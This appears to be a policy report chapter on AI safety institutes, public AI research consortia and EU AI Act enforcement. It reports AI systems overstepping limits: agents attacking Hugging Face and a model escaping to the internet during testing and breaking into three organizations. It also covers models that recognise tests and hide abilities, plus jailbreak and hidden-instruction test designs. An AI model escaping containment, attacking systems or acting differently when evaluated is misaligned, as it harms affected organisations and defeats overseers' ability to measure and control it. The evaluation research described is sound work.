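The UN's scientific panel reviews research on AI but runs no tests. Several governments have set up institutes that do, and since November 2024 these institutes have compared their methods through an international network. Some treaty designs depend on the institutes, and one of these would let them pause the development of a model.

### What an institute does

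An institute's testers look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, by giving a model a set of tasks and grading its responses. They may then adjust the instructions and settings to see how well the model can do. Testers often need more access than a customer has, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task.

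The US institute, part of the Commerce Department, gets access to models through agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the newer agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the institute has completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

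The agreements are voluntary, which limits how hard evaluators can push companies. An interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said of the companies that outside testers "have to stay on their good side". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, all of which can weaken their results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that some companies have also committed to giving evaluators access to their operations. That could help, but a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment.

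The institutes differ considerably in powers and resources. The EU is represented in the network by its AI Office, which is also a regulator, while the US institute relies on companies' consent. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, a founder of the US effort writes that its "small, excellent team" had neither the money nor the access to work inside the frontier companies, and that this gap remains. In June 2026, a US House committee advanced a bill that would establish the institute in law and authorize its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

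The US institute's position has since become less secure. By November 2026 the "tiny" institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the institute's independence. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name.

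Joint work gives a rough idea of the other members' capacity. Singapore ran most of the language tests, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. Australia drew on researchers from five outside organizations for one exercise, according to its Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for another. A country can therefore contribute useful knowledge, especially of its own languages, even if it cannot examine a frontier model alone.

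### Ten members and a new name

The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025.

The UK became the network's coordinator at the same time. It organizes the shared work and leads the drafting of guidance, but it does not direct the other institutes. Officially, the new name reflects the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The trade publication MLex reported the change under a blunter headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).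 The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names.

The network's work has also changed. It mainly ran joint tests in its first year, but in 2026 it has mainly written guidance for private evaluators, to help businesses and governments adopt AI they can trust. Members may still be interested in dangerous capabilities despite the new name, since better measurement also serves safety. But a network whose stated purpose is measurement has less reason to say how to respond to alarming results.

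### Safeguards in ten languages

The network has held three joint testing exercises, more to improve testing methods than to rank models. The first took place in November 2024. According to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, the early exercises showed that small changes in method can have a large effect on results. The table compares the second and third exercises. The third had separate strands on common risks and cybersecurity.

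| | Multilingual exercise | Agents: data leaks and fraud | Agents: cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results | February 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two, unnamed | Two, unnamed |
| Languages | 10 | 9 | Not a variable |
| Test items | 699 prompts in English, over 6,000 translated | 156 tasks in each language | 119 tasks, ten attempts at each |
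| Disagreement between human and automated graders | Up to 18.9% in one language | 15–41%, depending on grader and language | Not measured |

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the multilingual exercise (Singapore AISI, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The two models tested had open weights, so anyone could download and run them. Of the 699 prompts, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Another 148 concerned privacy, and intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime had 100 each. A third model graded every response as acceptable or unacceptable. People who knew the language then checked the grades, and their judgement took precedence.

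The full results are in a report by Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards usually worked slightly better in English, except on privacy, where both models did worse in English than in their best other language, one of them by about 14 percentage points. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, where only about half the responses were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one of the models.

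The human and automated graders disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin Chinese at 10.6%. Most often, they disagreed about responses that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The automated grader accepted the response because of the warning, while the human grader thought it encouraged the test.

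Some prompts had no single right answer. Canada's graders noted that T. S. Eliot's poems have been out of copyright there since 2016, so a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* no longer tested whether a model would help break the law. This is a small problem for research but a larger one for a treaty, because the same response could be a violation in one member state and lawful in another.

Vij and colleagues recommended adapting prompts to each culture, trying several automated graders and giving people clearer rules for borderline cases. The network adopted some of these changes in its next exercise. It used two automated graders instead of one and kept their verdicts off the human graders' main worksheet so that people would judge independently.

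### Testing agents

The network published the first results of its exercise on AI agents at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, give the details. For the strand on data leaks and fraud, Singapore gave two models simulated tools, such as an email program, and set them three kinds of task:

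1. a harmful request, such as finding a fake passport, which the agent should refuse;
2. a harmless request involving a file or web page with a hidden malicious instruction, which the agent should ignore;
3. a harmless request with a risk the user had overlooked, such as posting a set of messages when one contains a password.

The better model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other passed 23%. These figures are well below those of the multilingual exercise, but the models and tasks were different. A pass also did not measure safety alone, because an agent failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such execution failures.

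On data leaks, the weaker model scored 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's graders found that it was worse at following instructions in Farsi, including malicious ones, and often couldn't finish the harm it had started. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A regulator that looked only at the score would have concluded that the model was safer in Farsi.

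Automated grading was also less reliable for agents. One grader's judgments differed from human ones on about 23% of tasks and the other's on about 28%, and both were too lenient in most languages. In one case, both graded a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Seah and colleagues recommend reporting each kind of task separately, writing specific grading rules for it and examining an agent's steps as well as the outcome.

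Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity strand. They tested two models on breaking into practice systems, using 40 tasks from Cybench, a difficult test, and 79 from Intercode, an easier one. The choice of test affected the results far more than any setting did. It made little difference to change the agents' instructions, remove one of their tools, or double the amount of text a model could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words).

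One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not on others, so a single attempt could easily have been misleading. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Faults in the test environment affected 13–40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

The published findings contain a mistake about temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the detailed analysis, Model E did worse at high temperatures and Model F was largely unaffected. The list of key findings and UK AISI's summary both swap the two models. The advice to try several settings on each model first is sound either way, but the error shows that even an exercise with this many contributors needs outside review.

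The United States does not appear among the participants in the multilingual or agent exercise, although the cybersecurity strand used its institute's version of Cybench. There seems to have been no fourth exercise. The January 2026 reports on the multilingual and agent exercises describe tests from 2025, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the network's July meeting in Seoul, mentions no new joint test.

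### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the network published eight practices that its members support. They are in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

1. decide what a test is for before they run it;
2. explain their methods so that others can repeat the work;
3. choose settings that suit the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its ordinary one;
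4. check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts;
5. describe each test separately;
6. make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
7. state how uncertain the results are and make tests resemble real use;
8. consider different languages and cultures.

Several of these match lessons from the joint tests. They are also general enough that two institutes could follow all eight and still reach different conclusions about the same model.

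The members left open whether every test should start from a theory of how a capability could lead to harm, what to prioritize when resources are short, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it. By July, individual institutes had proposed answers to three of these five questions. Singapore's institute recommends testing complete systems in realistic conditions. Canada's wants evaluators to be open about purpose and method but to withhold material that could help someone build a weapon. France's advises starting with light tests and deciding in advance which results would change a decision.

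The network's first detailed guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), followed in July. It covers automatically graded tests. It recommends that evaluators adjust their methods on most of a test's questions and set aside 20–30% that they do not look at until the final run, so that they don't tune their methods to the questions they report on. They should also compare automated grades with human ones on a sample, keep full records and look for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online.

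The guidance doesn't cover tests of agents, attempts to get around safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, or how to interpret results. A government deciding whether to stop a frontier model would need nearly all of these. The network plans to address agents next.

### Could the network carry treaty duties?

The lack of a legal mandate is the easiest problem to solve, because a treaty could require its members to pass laws that let their own institutes demand models from companies and make the results binding. The institutes would then act under national law and use the network to agree on methods.

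China's absence is harder to make up for. The other institutes can download and test a Chinese open-weight model without permission, but only after its release, when it is too late to withhold it. They would need China's cooperation to test a model that its developer keeps private.

Members would also have to trust findings they could not check. The US government finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Some of the US institute's work still becomes public through partners. In October, for example, Scale AI released a test of chemistry risks that it had developed with the institute (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). But an unpublished framework is hard to reconcile with the openness that members endorsed in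 February, and other governments would have good reason to hesitate before relying on an American finding that an American model was safe.

No treaty could remove the limits of the tests. Suppose a treaty required agents to pass at least 50% of the tasks on data leaks and fraud, and a model passed 46% of the 156 tasks in one language. If those tasks were a random sample of the situations that matter, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. The true rate could be anywhere from 38% to 54%, so the institute could not be confident that the model had failed. If the institute relied on the better automated grader, people would also disagree with its grades on about 36 of the tasks. More tasks and more human graders would narrow the range but cost more.

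Larger samples would not help with a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how such a model might hide a dangerous ability or act more cooperatively than it would in real use. In the joint exercise, an agent invented an identity and applied for a US social security number when asked, but described the task as a simulation. Graders counted at least seven such cases in English. According to the network's guidance, a model may also recognize a test without mentioning it.

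These limits matter more for some treaty duties than for others. An institute that watches a model break into a well-defended system has strong evidence of a dangerous ability, whatever its other tests missed. It learns much less when the model fails to break in. A treaty could therefore reasonably require governments to share and respond to dangers that an institute has demonstrated, but it should not treat a test that finds no danger as certification that the model is safe.

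### The case for staying informal

Supporters of the present arrangement can reply that legal duties would break up the network, because its members disagree about the purpose of AI governance. The EU has binding rules for AI developers, while the US institute's task is to help industry develop voluntary standards. The US government says its aims in the network are to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" (NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026)). The United States has still remained a member under two very different administrations, and its institute hosted the San Diego meeting. The country might well have left if membership had obliged it to act on other countries' tests.

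This is a good argument, though nobody can test it. The government with the most frontier developers has stayed in contact with the others about methods, where agreement is easiest, and any later treaty would need those methods. Informality has drawbacks too. Members could drop "safety" from the name after one meeting, and any of them can decline to take part in a joint test. Informality also hasn't brought in China, which is unlikely to join a group that one leading member uses to counter authoritarian influence.

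The network should probably stay informal, with the legal duties placed elsewhere. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and the network's guidance can help evaluators meet that standard. A treaty could use the guidance in the same way, and the institutes could update the guidance without a treaty amendment.

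## Public research consortia

Safety institutes depend on companies for access to frontier models, and their tests cannot yet show that a model is safe. A publicly funded research consortium with its own staff and computers could work on both problems. According to *A CERN for AI and the global governance*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first proposed a "CERN for AI" in 2017. People now use the name for several incompatible plans.

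### Reasons for a public laboratory

Companies have little reason to pay for research that everyone can use. Chatham House, a British think tank, cites as examples benchmarks for a model's robustness, auditing tools, and datasets for finding harmful biases. A regulator with such tools would not have to rely on a developer's claims about how a model behaves. A public laboratory could also give safety researchers an alternative to working for a large company and help researchers in countries with little computing power.

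The safety institutes already do some of this, but they mostly study finished models. A consortium could train models to study them and spend years on a question such as why a model gives the answers it does.

Separate organizations can conduct AI research and provide access to AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, separates the AI Safety Project from a "Frontier AI Collaborative", which would widen access to advanced AI. This separation makes it easier to keep sensitive research confidential while offering ordinary AI services to many countries.

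### Three plans with one name

In early 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, designed an open laboratory for trustworthy AI in *Building CERN for AI*, which covers everything from the laboratory's mission to its legal basis. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wants companies and countries to merge their work into a project that becomes the world's leading AI developer, though he offers this in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* as a sketch for discussion. The most restrictive plan is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), which would make one laboratory the only place where anyone could lawfully develop advanced AI.

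| | CFG | Brundage | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU and neighbouring EEA countries, the UK, Switzerland and Canada, with partial membership for others | Companies, the United States and its allies at first; eventually every country | All countries that join the treaty, perhaps led by the United States and China |
| Funding | €30–35 billion over three years, mainly from the EU, governments and companies | No budget; companies pool computing power, and governments might supply electricity and physical security | Member states; no budget |
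| Secrecy | Open by default, with closed teams for sensitive work | Open about its aims and safety, but model weights and some methods stay secret | Isolated from the internet; staff could go to prison for leaks |
| Link to a treaty | Needs none, because EU law is enough | Can start without one | A treaty bans everyone else from training above a compute threshold |
| Link to safety institutes | No formal role, but the UK's institute is a model for fast hiring | No formal role; companies test each other's models | No formal role; national authorities audit models below the ban |

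### How the open laboratory would work

CFG models its proposed research structure on ARPA, the US defence agency that built the forerunner of the internet. Each programme director would get five to seven years and wide freedom to hire people and award grants. Most programmes could fail, since CFG thinks success in one in ten would justify the enterprise. At least a quarter of the spending on computing and staff would go to foundational research, such as designing models with mathematical limits on what they can do. CFG expects that without this minimum, money would shift towards applications with quicker results.

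Politicians from the member countries would sit on the board and decide strategy, but not run daily operations. Companies could advise the board but not vote. Full members would have access to sensitive research, while partial members would pay less and see only the rest.

The laboratory would publish its early models for anyone to download. If later models became too dangerous to publish, it would license them to vetted companies, and it would run the most dangerous ones itself and let customers use them remotely. The laboratory's managers and member governments would decide when to restrict access, and CFG does not propose giving an outside safety institute a veto.

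### How a joint project could take the lead

Brundage wants the members to work on security first. They would design chips and data centres that even the best-equipped thieves could not break into, then do safety research together and agree on a plan for building stronger models. They would pool their most valuable technical secrets only after these steps, because pooling them in an insecure project would make them easier to steal. They would then train AI well beyond human ability and share the benefits, often through weaker versions of the models.

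A large lead would also let the project slow down when safety required it. Brundage argues that if the project were far enough ahead, a small competitor could not catch up even by ignoring safety.

Getting that lead would be difficult. Brundage suggests that one company could contribute 1% of its computing power, a second could match it, and each could then offer more. Agreements could also be written to take effect only once enough companies had signed. But suppose five companies start with equal amounts of computing power. The project would have more than any one company kept only if each contributed more than a sixth of its total. To have ten times as much as any one company kept, it would need two-thirds from each. Until contributions reached roughly that level, the companies would still be racing each other.

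Brundage accepts that such a project could concentrate power dangerously. Governments and the public would therefore help decide how the AI should behave and how much risk to accept, and randomly selected people might make some of the decisions. Military use is one of the least settled parts of the sketch.

### What members of a closed laboratory would give up

MAGIC's researchers would first try to match the capabilities of existing models using designs they could prove safe, and would build more capable models only if they succeeded. Member governments would order cloud companies to block large training runs outside MAGIC, and would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

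Members would give up frontier development at home in return for a share of benefits such as new medicines. Most of their scientists would probably never see the advanced research, because Hausenloy and colleagues want the ban to cover many countries while keeping the laboratory's staff small. Staff would work in separate groups, and MAGIC would vet findings before sharing them even with member countries. A government might reasonably ask how it could confirm that the laboratory was safe.

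*Taking control* (2023) also makes MAGIC responsible for preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally. It would be better to give this job to a separate agency, as Cass-Beggs and colleagues do in their framework convention, so that MAGIC does not police its own monopoly. MAGIC would also need to be inspected. Hausenloy and colleagues think an auditing body could complement it, but do not describe that body's powers.

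They also leave aside whether the ban is politically feasible. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans, which a treaty would later link. This sequence is possible, but the first countries would have to stop their own companies before knowing whether others would follow.

### What Europe is paying for

By late 2026 nobody had built any of these laboratories. The nearest equivalents are European programmes, most of which buy computing power. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, claimed to have "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". A later commentary in Science|Business, *The European Commission is playing with words*, says the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what is needed.

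The largest is the EU's plan for up to seven "AI gigafactories". Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four would each have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips and three would each have at least 100,000. The call closed on 12 November 2026, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), which puts the planned budget at up to €10 billion of public money and €20 billion of private investment. european.cloud (2026) expects the awards in early 2027.

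Much less of this money is certain. The EU had firmly committed only about €1 billion when the call opened, and expected member states to match it. Further EU money depends on the bloc's next long-term budget. The sites will still use American chips, as Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, so they will reduce Europe's dependence on foreign data centres more than on foreign technology.

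Companies will build and run the AI gigafactories, and public bodies will buy time on them. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026), from the EU's supercomputing partnership, offers computing to public and private users in participating countries. A university in Kenya could not apply on the same terms as one in Finland, which could use the computing to study model safety. The tender's stated aims are sovereignty and competitiveness, and the arrangement does not give regulators their own experts.

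Smaller projects have made more progress. EuroHPC and six countries are paying for LUMI-AI, a €388 million supercomputer in Finland, according to *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenEuroLLM, a public project to build open language models for Europe, has produced Prelude, a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and has worked on one with 32 billion.

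In February 2026 the European Commission and EuroHPC launched a competition to fund one frontier model (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The winner, the EUROPA consortium, is led by the Italian company Domyn and will build an open-source model for all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The model should have more than 400 billion parameters (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*, 2026). It would be useful to governments and companies that want an alternative to American models, but size and language coverage do not make a model safe.

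Two programmes are closer to a research institution. RAISE, a pilot that began in November 2025, is meant to give scientists access to the gigafactories and has €75 million for training AI talent, according to ERA Portal Austria (2025). The Commission also wants to double its yearly spending on AI under Horizon Europe, its research programme, to more than €3 billion. France, Germany and the Commission planned a Frontier AI Initiative for early 2026. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* called it the best-funded non-profit AI initiative in the world. A July 2026 entry in the OECD's policy database, *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026), describes it as an effort to coordinate research, infrastructure and governance, which is looser than a single laboratory.

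The Current AI foundation, which is separate from the EU's own programmes, started at the Paris summit with $400 million in pledges and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. It supports public-interest AI, such as open datasets and tools, and does not aim to build the most capable models.

Private plans are far larger. In early 2025 Microsoft intended to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in a single year, and Science|Business put the Stargate project, led by OpenAI and its partners, at $500 billion. *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own* (Shelton, 2026) values the full gigafactory plan at about $34 billion, or about 7% of the Stargate figure. Both are headline figures, and Stargate's backers had not secured all the funding when they announced it. But CFG reports that companies such as OpenAI were already building clusters of more than 100,000 advanced chips in early 2025, before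 Europe had invited bids for sites of similar size.

### Cost, speed and security

A public laboratory would keep costing money after the first investment. CFG proposes spending about €25 billion of the budget on data centres, and AI chips last about four years on average. If half of that went on chips, replacing them would cost around €3 billion a year, about as much as the Commission hopes to spend annually on AI through Horizon Europe. CFG replies that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with relatively modest resources, has shown that the richest company does not always win. This is a better argument for research into how models work than for a plan to build the leading ones.

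Public projects are also slow. CERN's Large Hadron Collider took a decade to build. But Chatham House points out that an AI data centre is modular, so engineers can add chips as money arrives. CFG adds that EuroHPC, whose legal form it recommends, began operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. However, the EU's auditors found that EuroHPC had reached only 36 staff in 2023 and had missed its recruitment target. A public body that takes time to approve salaries may lose researchers to frontier companies.

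Security conflicts with openness in every version. A laboratory needs close access to companies' models to study the newest risks, and Chatham House warns that this may require copying them. Companies will resist if they think a copy could leak. Some research can use open models instead, but Brundage notes that these lag slightly behind the most advanced ones.

### Another competitor, or a substitute for rules

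A laboratory that builds strong models might speed up the race it was meant to ease. CFG wants its institution to eventually be able to work on the world's most advanced systems, which would make it another frontier developer. Brundage expects progress to accelerate once members pool their resources. Safety research also carries some of this risk. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model leaked, it could make the largest models much more powerful.

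Brundage argues that one careful leader would be safer than several close competitors. This is plausible if the competitors merge. But a new public laboratory that competed alongside them would have no lead that allowed it to slow down for safety, and political pressure to catch up could push its staff to take the same risks.

Another objection is that a laboratory would distract governments from regulation. Governments can announce a laboratory more easily than a ban because they can promise jobs and discoveries without requiring anyone to stop doing anything. Chatham House warns that focusing on technical fixes could draw attention away from regulation, accountability and public engagement, and that some harms appear only when people use a system in a particular setting. The objection is strongest if governments already know enough to set limits and lack only the will to enforce them.

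CFG replies that regulation alone will not solve the problem because nobody yet knows how to make frontier AI safe and reliable. This is true only of some rules. A government can require incident reports or protect whistleblowers without a new theory of AI, but it needs better science to decide whether a model has passed a safety test. A laboratory devoted to that science would support regulation, while one building a European rival to ChatGPT would mostly compete with regulation for money and ministers' time. MAGIC avoids this objection because its ban is a binding limit, but it depends on governments agreeing to the hardest rule first.

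### What CERN has and has not done

CERN shows that governments can share a machine too expensive for any one of them. European states founded it in 1954, partly to rebuild science after the Second World War, and it has since produced major discoveries and the World Wide Web. But Wright warned in a 2023 course project that using CERN as a model for AI can create false confidence that governments already know how to build an equivalent.

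CERN focuses on basic research and does not write safety rules for laboratories elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues cite its exclusive control of the Large Hadron Collider as a precedent for MAGIC, but CERN has that control because the collider is so expensive, and no treaty forbids other countries from building one. Several companies can already afford to train frontier models, so an AI laboratory could get a monopoly only if governments stopped those companies from training them.

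CERN's voting system is easier to copy. Each member state has one vote on its council, which usually decides by simple majority. Chatham House thinks this helps protect CERN from domination by one country or company. An open European laboratory could probably adopt the same rule. If Brundage's project adopted it, the United States would have to accept the same voting power as Finland over technology built largely by American companies.

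## Regional rules in Europe, Africa and Southeast Asia

The EU has a binding AI law with large fines and can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model. A public laboratory, the UN's scientific panel and the network of safety institutes cannot. The African Union has a strategy that its member states apply as they choose, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has voluntary guides for companies.

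| | EU | African Union | ASEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | AI Act (2024, amended 2026) | Continental AI Strategy (2024) | Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (2024), expanded in 2025 |
| Members | 27 | 55 | 11 |
| Addressed to | Companies and public bodies | Governments | Mainly companies |
| Enforcement | AI Office and national authorities | None | None |
| Highest fine | 7% of turnover or €35 million for banned practices; 3% or €15 million for most other breaches | None | None |

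### What the EU requires of model developers

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models matter most to a layered design, because they apply to the companies that build frontier systems. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. Their developers must document the models, give other companies the information they need to build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law covers any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is located, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

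Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

A compute threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, so the Act provides ways to correct both mistakes. A developer can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified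 alert" from the Act's scientific panel, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This panel of independent experts advises the EU and is unrelated to the UN's panel.

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the threshold, and it proves as good at breaking into computers as much larger models. The panel could alert the Commission, which could then impose the stricter duties. But the panel would first need evidence of the model's ability, which only the developer may have before release.

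The Commission must also update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. It does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months. The figure of 10²⁵ could therefore change within six months of a decision.

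The Commission has been slow to decide whether to update the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review among the year's priorities. But in April, with tens of models expected to pass the threshold within months, the Commission had still not committed itself to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

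### The code of practice

The Act's duties are broad, and a code of practice published in July 2025 adds detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. For example, the Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code sets deadlines, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harms.

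Signing is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act's duties still apply to both companies, so each must show in another way that it meets them.

Signing the code does not guarantee that a company complies with the law. Only a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has formally recognised, creates a legal presumption of compliance. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any such standard for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The EU also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act, on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect" (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The code remains the most detailed public account of what the EU expects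 from a frontier developer, and other regions can borrow from it without adopting the Act.

### The digital omnibus

Regulation 2026/1744, the "digital omnibus" on AI, amended the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it became law on 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules on high-risk AI were due to apply.

High-risk systems are those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The omnibus postponed the rules for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

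The regulation gives two reasons for the delay. Companies lacked the technical standards that would tell them how to comply, and many governments had not set up the authorities that would check. The record supports both. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards by October 2026. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for supervision. The delay was probably sensible given these problems, but the EU and its governments were largely responsible for them.

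A company that puts a system such as a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling it after that date without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The delay in applying these requirements also affects the Council of Europe's treaty, which the EU has promised to implement through the Act. If the treaty took effect in spring 2027, a rejected job applicant would still have to wait for most of the protection that the Act is supposed to provide.

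The omnibus also made some rules stricter. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The developer of a general system breaks the ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer has no reasonable safeguards against them.

It also shifted some supervision from national authorities to the European Commission. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, now also supervises most applications whose maker built the underlying model, as well as AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. It therefore supervises both ChatGPT and the model behind it. If a small firm uses the same model in its own hiring tool, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model.

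The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the omnibus changes more cosmetic than real. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that they only give Brussels more time. That is fair for high-risk systems, whose main duties will eventually take effect much as planned. But the omnibus did not change the timetable for the rules on frontier models, and enforcement of those rules began on schedule.

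### The first enforcement cases

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, restrict access to the market and impose fines (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

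For the applications it supervises, the AI Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to comply. At the 5% rate, these payments would equal the maximum fine of 3% of yearly turnover after 219 days.

The first cases arose from events in July, when the duties applied but the fines did not. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and broke into three organizations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

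The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could withdraw or even recall a model (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies requests about the incidents. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

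By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and nobody had yet paid a fine. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

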